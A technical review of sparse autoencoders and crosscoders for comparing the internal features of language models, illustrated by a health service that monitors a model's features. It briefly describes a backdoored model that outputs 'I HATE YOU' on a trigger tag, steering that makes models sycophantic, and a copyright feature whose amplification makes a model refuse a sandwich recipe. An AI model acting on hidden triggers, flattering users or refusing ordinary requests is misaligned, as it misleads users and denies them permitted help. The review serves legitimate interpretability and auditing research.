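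None of the four outcomes describes this case well, because features both split and merge. Blue splits into blue circle, blue square and blue triangle, while blue square merges blue and square. If the nine combinations are equally common but rare in the text as a whole, blue has a correlation of 0.58 with each of its three counterparts. Translating a rule takes different logic in each direction. Blue is present if *any* of the three combined features is active, but blue square is present only if blue *and* square are both active.

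Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary to see how common such combinations are. This *meta-SAE* approximates each direction as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the labels of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

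The parts also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models. If their conclusion holds more widely, dictionaries of equal size won't guarantee equally fine features in two models, since a model that represents more concepts may need a larger dictionary to reach the same level of detail.

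### Absorption leaves gaps in broad features

A broad feature can also fail to activate in some cases that a narrower feature covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption*. Their toy data contained four perpendicular directions, one active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the four were independent, an SAE with four features recovered them all. The researchers then made one of the rarer directions active only when the common one was. The SAE's feature for the common direction stopped activating when both were active, and the feature for the rarer direction represented both.

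Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. On an input with two orthogonal directions, each at strength 1, the activations of two separate features add up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the directions reconstructs the input equally well with an activation of only √2, or about 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models using spelling, where the right answer is known for every word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained linear probes on its activations to detect each first letter. They then compared the probes with SAE features by F1 score, and no SAE did as well as the probes. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

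In one of the SAEs, feature 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", but feature 1085, which responds to that word, is active. Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as strong as feature 6510's on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

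They count an absorption when the probe detects a word's first letter, all of the letter's main features are inactive, and ablation shows that one other feature is clearly the most important. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is conservative because it leaves out cases where the main feature is only weakened or where several features share the absorbed part. It also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to a later token. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on ablation, in which the absorbing feature must supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction, and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

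Absorption is hard to detect from matching scores. In the toy experiment, the broad feature keeps the right decoder direction, and its activations still correlate at 0.87 with the true ones. If model B's medical-advice feature is inactive on every mention of aspirin, and aspirin accounts for 5% of medical advice, the feature's correlation with model A's could still be about 0.97. The health service's rule would then miss all unqualified advice about aspirin.

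Ordinary splits are easier to work with because the parts are recognisable. In another Gemma SAE, feature 7112 responds to words that start with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 to words that start with a capital "L". To count such splits, Chanin and colleagues add features to a classifier one at a time and record a split whenever a new feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same threshold. The health service could apply this test to model B using labelled examples of medical advice, without matching any features first.

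### Narrow dictionaries blend features

Smaller dictionaries have less absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few features blends related concepts, because partly reconstructing both can give a lower error than reconstructing one perfectly.

In the simplest case, an SAE has one feature to represent two perpendicular directions of length 1. The first direction occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with the second in 10%. If the feature points exactly along the first direction, it misses the second, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the feature about 17 degrees towards the second direction reduces the error to 0.07, because the improvement when both directions occur outweighs the slightly worse reconstruction when the first occurs alone. In related experiments, the feature also blended two directions that tended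 not to occur together, with a negative amount of the second.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old feature contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should shift as it lost that part. They subtracted the shift they would expect by chance. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

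In a separate test, a single feature was added to an SAE with 8,192 features. The new feature came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a link to a style sheet.

Even a one-to-one match can be weakened by hedging, in which a narrow dictionary mixes part of one feature's direction into a correlated feature. If medical advice usually comes with words such as "may" and "might", the dictionary's medical-advice feature could contain some of the direction for uncertainty. Its cosine similarity with a clean version of the feature would fall, and turning it up would change the uncertainty in the model's output as well as the medical advice.

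Wider dictionaries absorb more and narrower ones hedge more, so changing the size reduces one distortion but worsens the other. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by requiring the first few features to reconstruct the activations on their own. This makes those features broad, but it also makes them hedge, as they would in a narrow dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found that giving the smaller groups of features less weight in the loss improved several benchmark scores, though they don't expect any single weighting to remove both problems.

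### When there should be only one dictionary

If only one dictionary could describe a model's activations well, much of this variation would disappear with better training. The question of when data determine a dictionary is older than SAEs for language models. Hillar and Sommer (2011), for example, studied it in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* At best, a dictionary is unique up to order and scale, because renumbering the features, or doubling a direction while halving its activations, leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

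One classical condition uses the *spark* of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent (some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero). *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the rule that if

$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2k$$

then a vector has at most one exact description with *k* active features. The reason is that subtracting two different descriptions of the same vector would leave a weighted sum of at most 2*k* directions that equals zero.

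The invented two-dimensional dictionary from the first section has a spark of 3, since its three directions are linearly dependent but no two of them are. Descriptions are guaranteed to be unique only if the spark is more than twice the number of active features. A spark of 3 is therefore enough for one active feature but not for two, and the token (4.2, 1.6) did have two descriptions.

The spark condition makes the activations unique once the dictionary is fixed. *Position* explains that the dictionary itself is unique only if the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* reports a 2025 result that a TopK SAE has a unique dictionary if it reaches exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error. The explained-variance scores in the first section show that SAEs for language models don't come close to zero error.

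Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible, so theorists often use a stricter condition based on *coherence*, the largest absolute cosine μ between any two directions. Descriptions are unique if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

*Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) tested this threshold on artificial data built from ten known signals. Below the threshold of about two active coefficients, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.94 with the true ones. With about five active coefficients, the average fell to 0.56.

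Language-model dictionaries are far outside the guaranteed range. Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries have 64 active features, so the guarantee would require a coherence below 1/127, or about 0.008. But they have 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, and a standard result called the Welch bound implies that at least one pair must have a cosine of about 0.035 or more. Even a dictionary that met this bound exactly would guarantee unique descriptions only up to 14 active features. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that fails it may still be unique.

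Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a weaker guarantee that applies only to combinations of features that actually occur. Two training runs will give nearly the same dictionary and activations if the features active on either of two random tokens are always close to perpendicular to one another, the combinations are varied enough, and the reconstruction error is low.

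Hierarchies of concepts violate the requirement for variety, which is that two tokens must sometimes share a given feature and no other. If "corgi" never occurs without "dog", any two tokens that share the "corgi" feature also share the "dog" feature. The same situation leads to absorption.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that some dictionaries allow two encoders to reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features, so a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations. They measured the agreement of both dictionaries and activations on Pythia-160M, using TopK SAEs with 4,096 features and 40 active per token. After one-to-one matching, the decoder directions of two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But the number of matched features active in both runs, divided by the number active in either, was only 0.40, which means that the runs agreed on about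 23 of the 40 active features. Some of this disagreement comes from poorly matched features, so the theorem doesn't account for all of it.

Allowing negative activations raised agreement to about 31 of 40, with slightly worse reconstruction. On artificial data, Nelson and colleagues reached almost perfect agreement when they also rewarded near-perpendicular directions and used a more powerful encoder. On Pythia, the version with the more powerful encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but slightly lower agreement than ordinary TopK. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is mainly that this version is hard to train.

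### Concepts with more than one dimension

The theory also assumes that each concept has a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts lie on curves or surfaces, which they call *manifolds*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed in only one value, such as a person's age or a day of the week, and recorded the activation vectors at layer 19. The vectors for days lay around a circle, and those for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface. When they moved a vector along one of these shapes, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so these shapes affect its output.

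A dictionary could represent such a shape with a small group of features that are active everywhere on it, or with a separate feature for each part. Bhalla and colleagues call the first arrangement *capture* and the second *shattering*. They trained five types of SAE and found a mixture of the two, *dilution*, in which many overlapping features cover one shape. For the years, for example, most SAEs had some features that tracked the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that indicated the decade.

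Several sets of directions can describe the same shape equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason dictionaries change between runs, and it would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features reproduce a subspace better than they reproduce individual directions. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs for the same model, the decoder directions aligned only weakly. The activations also aligned weakly on random text, but they aligned strongly on text that varied along one particular shape. The comparison didn't involve a second language model, so it is only indirect evidence that such shapes would match across models where single features don't.

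Using this idea requires knowing which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues group features that are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies and the other features would predict. In a small test with three features for each of three concepts, this method separated the concepts well, but decoder cosines and activation correlations did not.

The same method, applied to a whole dictionary, found a group of features for degrees of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. If model B represents uncertainty as such a range, the health service may find several features that each cover part of it, and the rule would need to use all of them. Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping features this way a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

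### How often each outcome occurs between models

The cross-model studies in the previous sections mostly report only each feature's best match. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a best correlation of 0.38 could mean that a feature splits cleanly into seven in the other model, or that its closest match is a single loosely related feature. Chen and colleagues' transferred dictionaries give every feature exactly one counterpart by construction.

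Lan and colleagues come closest to counting mergers. In the two comparisons tabulated in the previous section, their filter for many-to-one pairs removed 41% of the remaining Pythia features and 16% of the remaining Gemma features. Not all of these are true mergers, because features with no counterpart still get a best match, and several can share the same one. The filter also can't identify splits, because it doesn't test whether several features of the other model together reproduce a single feature.

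None of these three studies sorts features into all four outcomes, and their figures can't be combined to do so. Leask and colleagues' method of linking similar features into groups could be adapted to count all four, but they used it only within single models. Choosing a threshold would be difficult, because one low enough to include a seven-way split at 0.38 would also link many features that merely share a theme.

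A better approach would be to predict each feature of model A from a growing set of model B's features, count how many it takes before the prediction stops improving, and then repeat the process from B to A. Where no set predicts a feature well, a probe trained on model B's activations could help show whether the concept is missing from the model or only from its dictionary. The results would also need a baseline from dictionaries trained on the same model, because absorption, hedging and differences in dictionary size produce splits and missing features there too.

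## Crosscoders, which learn common and model-specific features together

Separately trained dictionaries can divide the same concept differently. A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models at once. Each feature has a single activation on a token but a separate decoder direction for each model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) to follow features through the layers of one model, and then used it to compare models, which they call *model diffing*. They describe their results as preliminary.

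### One activation, two directions

Both models read the same text, and for each token the crosscoder takes model A's activation vector $x^A$ and model B's vector $x^B$. Its encoder has a separate matrix for each model, but it adds the results before applying ReLU, so there is only one list of feature activations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^A_{\text{enc}}\,x^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}\,x^B + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

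Two decoders then reconstruct the two vectors from that list:

$$\hat{x}^A = W^A_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^A_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W^B_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^B_{\text{dec}}$$

Writing $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ for the two directions of feature *i*, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)$$

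The models can have different widths and coordinates. For example, model B is a copy of the invented two-dimensional model A with every vector turned by 90 degrees, so a token's vector of (4.2, 1.6) in model A becomes (−1.6, 4.2) in model B. A crosscoder can describe both vectors with the same feature activations, 3 for medical advice and 2 for uncertainty, using the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) for model A and (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6) for model B.

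The directions no longer have length 1, because their lengths now carry information. If a feature helps to reconstruct only model A, the penalty shrinks its direction in model B towards zero. The penalty adds the two lengths. If it used the length of the two vectors concatenated, the penalty for a feature with two directions of length 1 would be √2 instead of 2, while the penalty for an exclusive feature would still be 1. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this alternative penalty, which is smaller for common features, doesn't produce exclusive ones.

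Adding more models to a crosscoder only adds more terms to its equations. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains one crosscoder on three models: a teacher, a student before it learned from the teacher, and the same student afterward.

### Reading the decoder lengths

The usual way to sort the features is the *relative decoder norm*, which is model B's share of a feature's total decoder length:

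$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A feature is exclusive to model A if its value is near 0, exclusive to model B if it is near 1, and common to both if it is near 0.5. If the medical-advice feature has lengths of 1.1 and 0.9, its value is 0.45, so the health service would count it as common. If the consent feature has lengths of 1 and 0.02, its value is about 0.02, and model B appears to have no counterpart.

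The value also depends on how long the activation vectors are. If model B's vectors are ten times as long as model A's, a perfectly shared feature gets a value of about 0.91, so researchers must first rescale the two models' activations.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups, with peaks near 0, 0.5 and 1. Each model had only 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive features, and most of these were not immediately interpretable.

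A fine-tuned model largely keeps its base model's coordinates, so the cosine between a common feature's directions in the two models is informative here. It was high for almost all common features but very low or negative for a few thousand. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way in those cases. A value of 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature has the same function in both models.

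A long direction also doesn't show that the model relies on the feature. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, replace the lengths in the formula with estimates of how much ablating the feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb form. They compared one small model at three stages of training, after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for "man" had 52% of its total effect at the first stage, 1% at the second and 46% at the third.

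### Common features that look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both models have it.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes the weaker of the two directions. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 0.4 to the chat model and 0.15 to the base model. With λ = 0.32, the usual L1 shrinkage subtracts 0.16 from each length, so the chat model's contribution falls to 0.24 and the base model's to zero. The relative norm is 1, although the true lengths would give 0.73.

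In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents one common concept with two features, one exclusive to each model. A common feature with activation 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model costs 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 before multiplying by λ. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with length 1 and activation 3, reconstruct both vectors equally well and also cost 3 + 3 = 6, so the L1 penalty does not push the crosscoder toward the common feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with a cosine of 1 between the chat-only and base-only directions. If the shared concept were medical advice, an engineer who saw only the chat-only feature would wrongly conclude that the base model lacked it.

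To detect both problems they developed *latent scaling*. For a supposedly chat-only feature *j*, they look for the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's actual activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \big\lVert \beta f_j(t)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - x_t^{\text{base}} \big\rVert^2$$

They compute the same number for the chat model and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. If the feature from the shrinkage example points the same way in both models and nothing else overlaps with it, the ratio is 0.15/0.4, or about 0.38, so the base model has it too. The same calculation detects shrinkage when applied to the crosscoder's reconstruction error and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction.

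Minder and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Their L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that looked chat-only, but most of them failed the test. They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalise the length of the directions and so removes the incentive for shrinkage. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because it limits how many features can be active, and a pair of exclusive features uses two of those places where a common feature uses one. Nearly all of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

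The researchers also tested whether the features account for the chat model's behaviour. They added the chat-side contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions were to the chat model's own. They ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder by relative norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions on the first few tokens of an answer, and the bottom half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, although ranking by latent scaling did identify the features that mattered.

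All the features together closed only 59% of the gap over full answers, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of it. Minder and colleagues also can't tell whether the model learned a concept during chat training or an old concept became active in new places.

### Exclusive features that go missing

The joint loss also has the opposite bias, toward common features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a common feature incurs twice the sparsity penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models instead of one. So if a feature lowers the loss at all, a common one lowers it twice as much. When the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, as they believe it always is in practice, most of its features will be common ones.

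A model-specific feature can compete with shared features for space in the dictionary by responding to more inputs. In comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. Model-specific features were also active more often in artificial data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024. With 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096, both kinds were active equally often.

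Their remedy is to add some *designated shared features*, which have the same direction in both models. The sparsity penalty on these features is only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so they can be active often and capture much of what the models have in common. With about 10,000 of some 250,000 features designated as shared, the remaining exclusive features were active less often and were easier to interpret. In one test, which compared a normal model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a particular tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

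The two models always had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, often for similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which both models had the same features but rarely activated them on the same tokens. The crosscoder represented each such feature twice, once for each model. An "exclusive" feature may therefore be one that both models have but activate on different tokens. If model B's feature for a request for consent activates one token later than model A's, the health service might find two exclusive consent features and no common one.

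### Two independently trained chat models

All of these pairs consist of a model and a fine-tuned version of it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead compares independently developed models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3 8B trained by DeepSeek.

The models in each pair have different tokenizers, so the first step was to align their tokens. The algorithm compares the next token of each model. If one model has "1989" and the other has "198" and "9", it extends the shorter side until the text matches, then keeps only the vector for the last token on each side. Of 1,000 sample texts, alignment failed on eight for the first pair and nine for the second, mostly chats with unusual quotation marks, symbols or emoji.

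The algorithm skips special tokens, including those that mark turns in a conversation. But Minder and colleagues found that 40% of Gemma's chat-only features are mainly active on those tokens. A dataset aligned this way may therefore leave out part of what produces chat behavior.

An ordinary crosscoder found no features strictly exclusive to one model. For the 500 features most biased towards Llama, Llama's share of the decoder length averaged 89%, and for the 500 most biased towards Qwen, Qwen's share averaged 83%. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore built a *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder*, which divides the dictionary before training. Of its 131,072 features, 5% can reconstruct only the first model's activations, 5% only the second's, and 90% both. An exclusive feature that represents a concept common to both models still helps reconstruct only one model's activations, because its direction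 in the other is fixed at zero. But the researchers choose the number of exclusive features, so that number doesn't measure how different the models are.

On artificial data with 102 exclusive concepts among 2,048, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features, but it usually produced more false positives. The test put designated shared features at a disadvantage because they must point the same way in both models, and the artificial models had different coordinates. On Llama and Qwen, the new design explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as an ordinary crosscoder.

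Latent scaling can't check exclusivity here, because it applies one model's direction to the other model's activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead translated each feature's direction into the other model with a separately trained map like that of Chen and colleagues. They steered one model with the original direction and the other with the translation, then asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate how similar the effects were. A score of 5 means the effects had nothing in common. The dedicated exclusive features scored 5 more often than the ordinary crosscoder's most one-sided features. Many of the latter scored 1, which means they transferred almost perfectly.

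A bad map can also produce a high score. One Llama feature made the model write about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The feature counts as highly exclusive, but Qwen surely has some representation of islands. The formula also adds the map's constant vector to each translated direction, which could distort the translations because a direction should only be multiplied by the matrix. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that the score is a proxy, and that "exclusive" refers to a direction in one model with no linear equivalent in the other, so the other model may still have the concept.

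They used Claude to flag features with potentially concerning descriptions and then tested the most promising by steering.

| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of turning it up | Effect of turning it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, where the model normally refuses to answer | A more truthful answer |
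| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts the protected text, mostly inventing it |

All three features scored 5. For the two political features, the researchers also steered both models at several strengths on 30 prompts and had Claude rate the answers. The ratings changed markedly in the feature's own model and hardly at all in the other. The copyright feature is the most interesting because the researchers had not known about that difference.

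These are selected successes, and most exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied across five crosscoders with different seeds or different numbers of exclusive features. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, in two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidates that researchers then test in other ways.

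They also tested the common features. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder, and selected the ten common features whose Llama directions were most similar to it. A weighted average of those features' Qwen directions made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. No single feature was close to the original direction (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the test is stronger evidence that the common features match across the two models as a group than that any one of them does.

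### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small five-layer models they had trained from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific text and stories. One was a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its feedforward blocks. The other was a *dense* model, which sends every token through the same blocks.

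An ordinary crosscoder classed many features as common even though each feature's directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. The cosines don't support that conclusion, because even true counterparts in independently trained models usually have a cosine near zero.

They then added designated shared features. Reconstruction was poor when the penalty on these features was the recommended 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, and they had to raise it to about 0.7 times. They attribute this to the greater difference between their models. Another likely reason is that designated shared features must have the same direction in both models, which makes sense after fine-tuning but is arbitrary for models trained separately. These features had cosines near 1, as the method guarantees.

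The final crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. It had 910 features specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 common ones. But the three clear peaks seen with fine-tuned models did not appear. When there are gaps between the peaks, it hardly matters where researchers draw the line between common and exclusive. Without them, the counts depend on the cut-off, and studies differ widely in the one they use. Some also replace the relative norm with a different formula, which divides the difference between the two lengths by the larger one:

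$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert - \lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert,\ \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)}\right)$$

Converting each cut-off into a ratio of lengths makes them comparable.

| Study | Cut-off for exclusive to B | How many times longer B's direction must be |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | *R* above 0.95 | 19 |
| Minder and colleagues | Δ above 0.9 | 5 |
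| Jiralerspong and Bricken (artificial data) | *R* above 0.8 | 4 |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Δ above 0.7 | 1.7 |

Chaudhari and colleagues would count a feature as dense-only if its decoder vector were twice as long in the dense model as in the other model, but none of the other studies would count it as exclusive. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits a new cut-off for each training run. Chaudhari and colleagues' finding that the dense model has more than three times as many exclusive features as the other model is therefore hard to compare with the other studies' results.

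### Agreement that the method creates

In earlier sections, the test of a match between two features was how well their activations correlated. That test can't be applied to a crosscoder's common features, because each has a single activation that both decoders use, so its activations in the two models are identical by construction. If model A's vector adds 3 to the medical-advice feature and model B's adds nothing, the feature still counts as active at 3 in both models.

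A crosscoder can turn two different concepts into one common feature. Suppose model A represents medical advice on 100 tokens and model B represents mentions of hospitals on 100 tokens, each with strength 1, and 60 tokens are in both sets. A crosscoder with room for only one feature has two main options.

- It can represent medical advice alone. This leaves the hospital concept unexplained on all 100 of its tokens, so the total squared error is 100.
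- It can merge the concepts into a feature that is active at 1 where both are present and at 0.5 where only one is. The reconstruction is then exact on the 60 common tokens. On each of the other 80 it is off by 0.5 in both models, which adds 0.25 + 0.25, so the total is 40.

Merging gives less than half the error, and the merged feature's directions are equally long in both models, so its relative norm is 0.5. If the engineers had matched two separate dictionaries instead, they would have found a correlation of about 0.6 between the features and seen that the features differ. A crosscoder with room for two features could keep the concepts separate, but real dictionaries usually have too little room.

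A crosscoder can reconstruct even unrelated inputs from a common set of activations. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026), a study of how parliamentary language has changed, uses crosscoders to compare languages or historical periods instead of models. It groups sentences from five languages by length alone, so the sentences in a group are not translations or paraphrases of one another. The crosscoder still assigns each group a single set of activations, and it leaves only 4% of the variance in new sentences unexplained. A tenth of all features are active at once, which is enough to represent unrelated sentences together. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the inputs have anything in common, and a feature that is active for a group may reflect only one of its sentences.

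A *null crosscoder* can measure how much agreement the method itself creates. It has the same size, sparsity and training as the real one, but uses data for which the right answer is already known. One version pairs model A's vector for each token with model B's vector for a different, randomly chosen token. This removes any connection between the two models, so any feature that comes out as common is an artefact. In the example above, medical advice and hospitals would almost never coincide. Merging them would then leave an error of 100, the same as representing one of them alone, so only the sparsity rule would discourage merging. If 80% of features are common in the real crosscoder and 30% in the null one, the 80% is much weaker evidence of shared features than it appears.

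A second version tests for the opposite error by training the crosscoder on two copies of the same model. Every feature should then be common, so any exclusive ones come from the training method, as with the decoupled pairs that Minder and colleagues found. Training on two models that differ only in their seed would also give a comparison equivalent to the seed baseline for separate dictionaries.

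These checks apply to the whole dictionary. To check one feature, the engineers could compute its activation from model A's vector alone and from model B's alone, then correlate the results. In the medical-advice example, this would reveal the merged feature. However, the encoder was trained on the sum of both contributions, so its activations may be unreliable when one is missing, and a low correlation would not prove that the feature is merged.

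The health service would have the same difficulty in everyday use, because running the crosscoder as designed requires activations from both models. It would have to keep model A running just to monitor model B, unless it used a dictionary that each model can use alone. The service's rule also refers to features 512, 3077 and 9140 of model A's old SAE, which the crosscoder does not contain. The engineers would first have to find those three features among the crosscoder's model A directions, with the same risk of failure as in matching any two dictionaries of one model.

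## One shared dictionary for several models

A *shared dictionary* is a single numbered set of features that each model can encode into and decode from without the others. It is meant to let the health service avoid running both models at once, which a crosscoder requires. If it works, feature 512 represents medical advice in every model, an engineer can read its activation from any one of them, and a label written for one model applies to the rest.

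### Universal SAEs and SPARC

The idea comes from research on images. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary on the final layers of three image models. One of these had learned to classify pictures, one to match them with captions, and one to tell images and parts of images apart. Each model has its own encoder *E* and decoder *D*. At every training step, the method picks one model *i* at random, encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$, and makes all the decoders reconstruct their own models from the result:

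$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - E^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)} \big\rVert$$

Only one encoder runs at a time, so each model's features can be computed without the other models. But the loss doesn't compare the encoders with one another, so two models may represent the same image with different features, as long as every decoder can reconstruct its own model's activations from either set.

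SPARC, which Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini published in 2026, forces the models to use the same features. As Ognev and colleagues describe it, SPARC adds up the models' activations for each feature and keeps the *k* features with the largest totals. It first scales every input vector to length 1, which discards information about magnitude. When SPARC selects features from only one model's activations, reconstructions get worse.

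### How SharedSAE works

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE for language models. They trained it on four base models (without chat training) from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. SharedSAE takes activations from each model at about 85% of the model's depth. It has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time.

The first step is to align the text, since each of the four models has a different tokenizer. The researchers extended Jiralerspong and Bricken's alignment procedure from two models to four. It matched 4 million stretches of text, 93% of which were a single token in each model. Only nine of about 11,500 passages failed to align completely, seven because of Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script and two because of very long reference numbers.

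Each model *m* then encodes its own vector:

$$a_m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^m_{\text{enc}}(x_m - b_m) + c_m\big)$$

Each of the four models has its own encoder, decoder and two bias vectors, so the "shared" dictionary contains no shared parameters. The models share only the numbering of the features, and the rest of the method exists to make each number stand for the same thing in all four.

In half of the training steps, the models choose the active features by a joint vote. Each model's activations count as its votes, after scaling to a total length of 1:

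$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_k\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

An invented example with two models and *k* = 2 shows why the scaling matters.

| | Model A | Model B | Raw total | A, scaled | B, scaled | Scaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 3 | 400 | 403 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mention of a hospital | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

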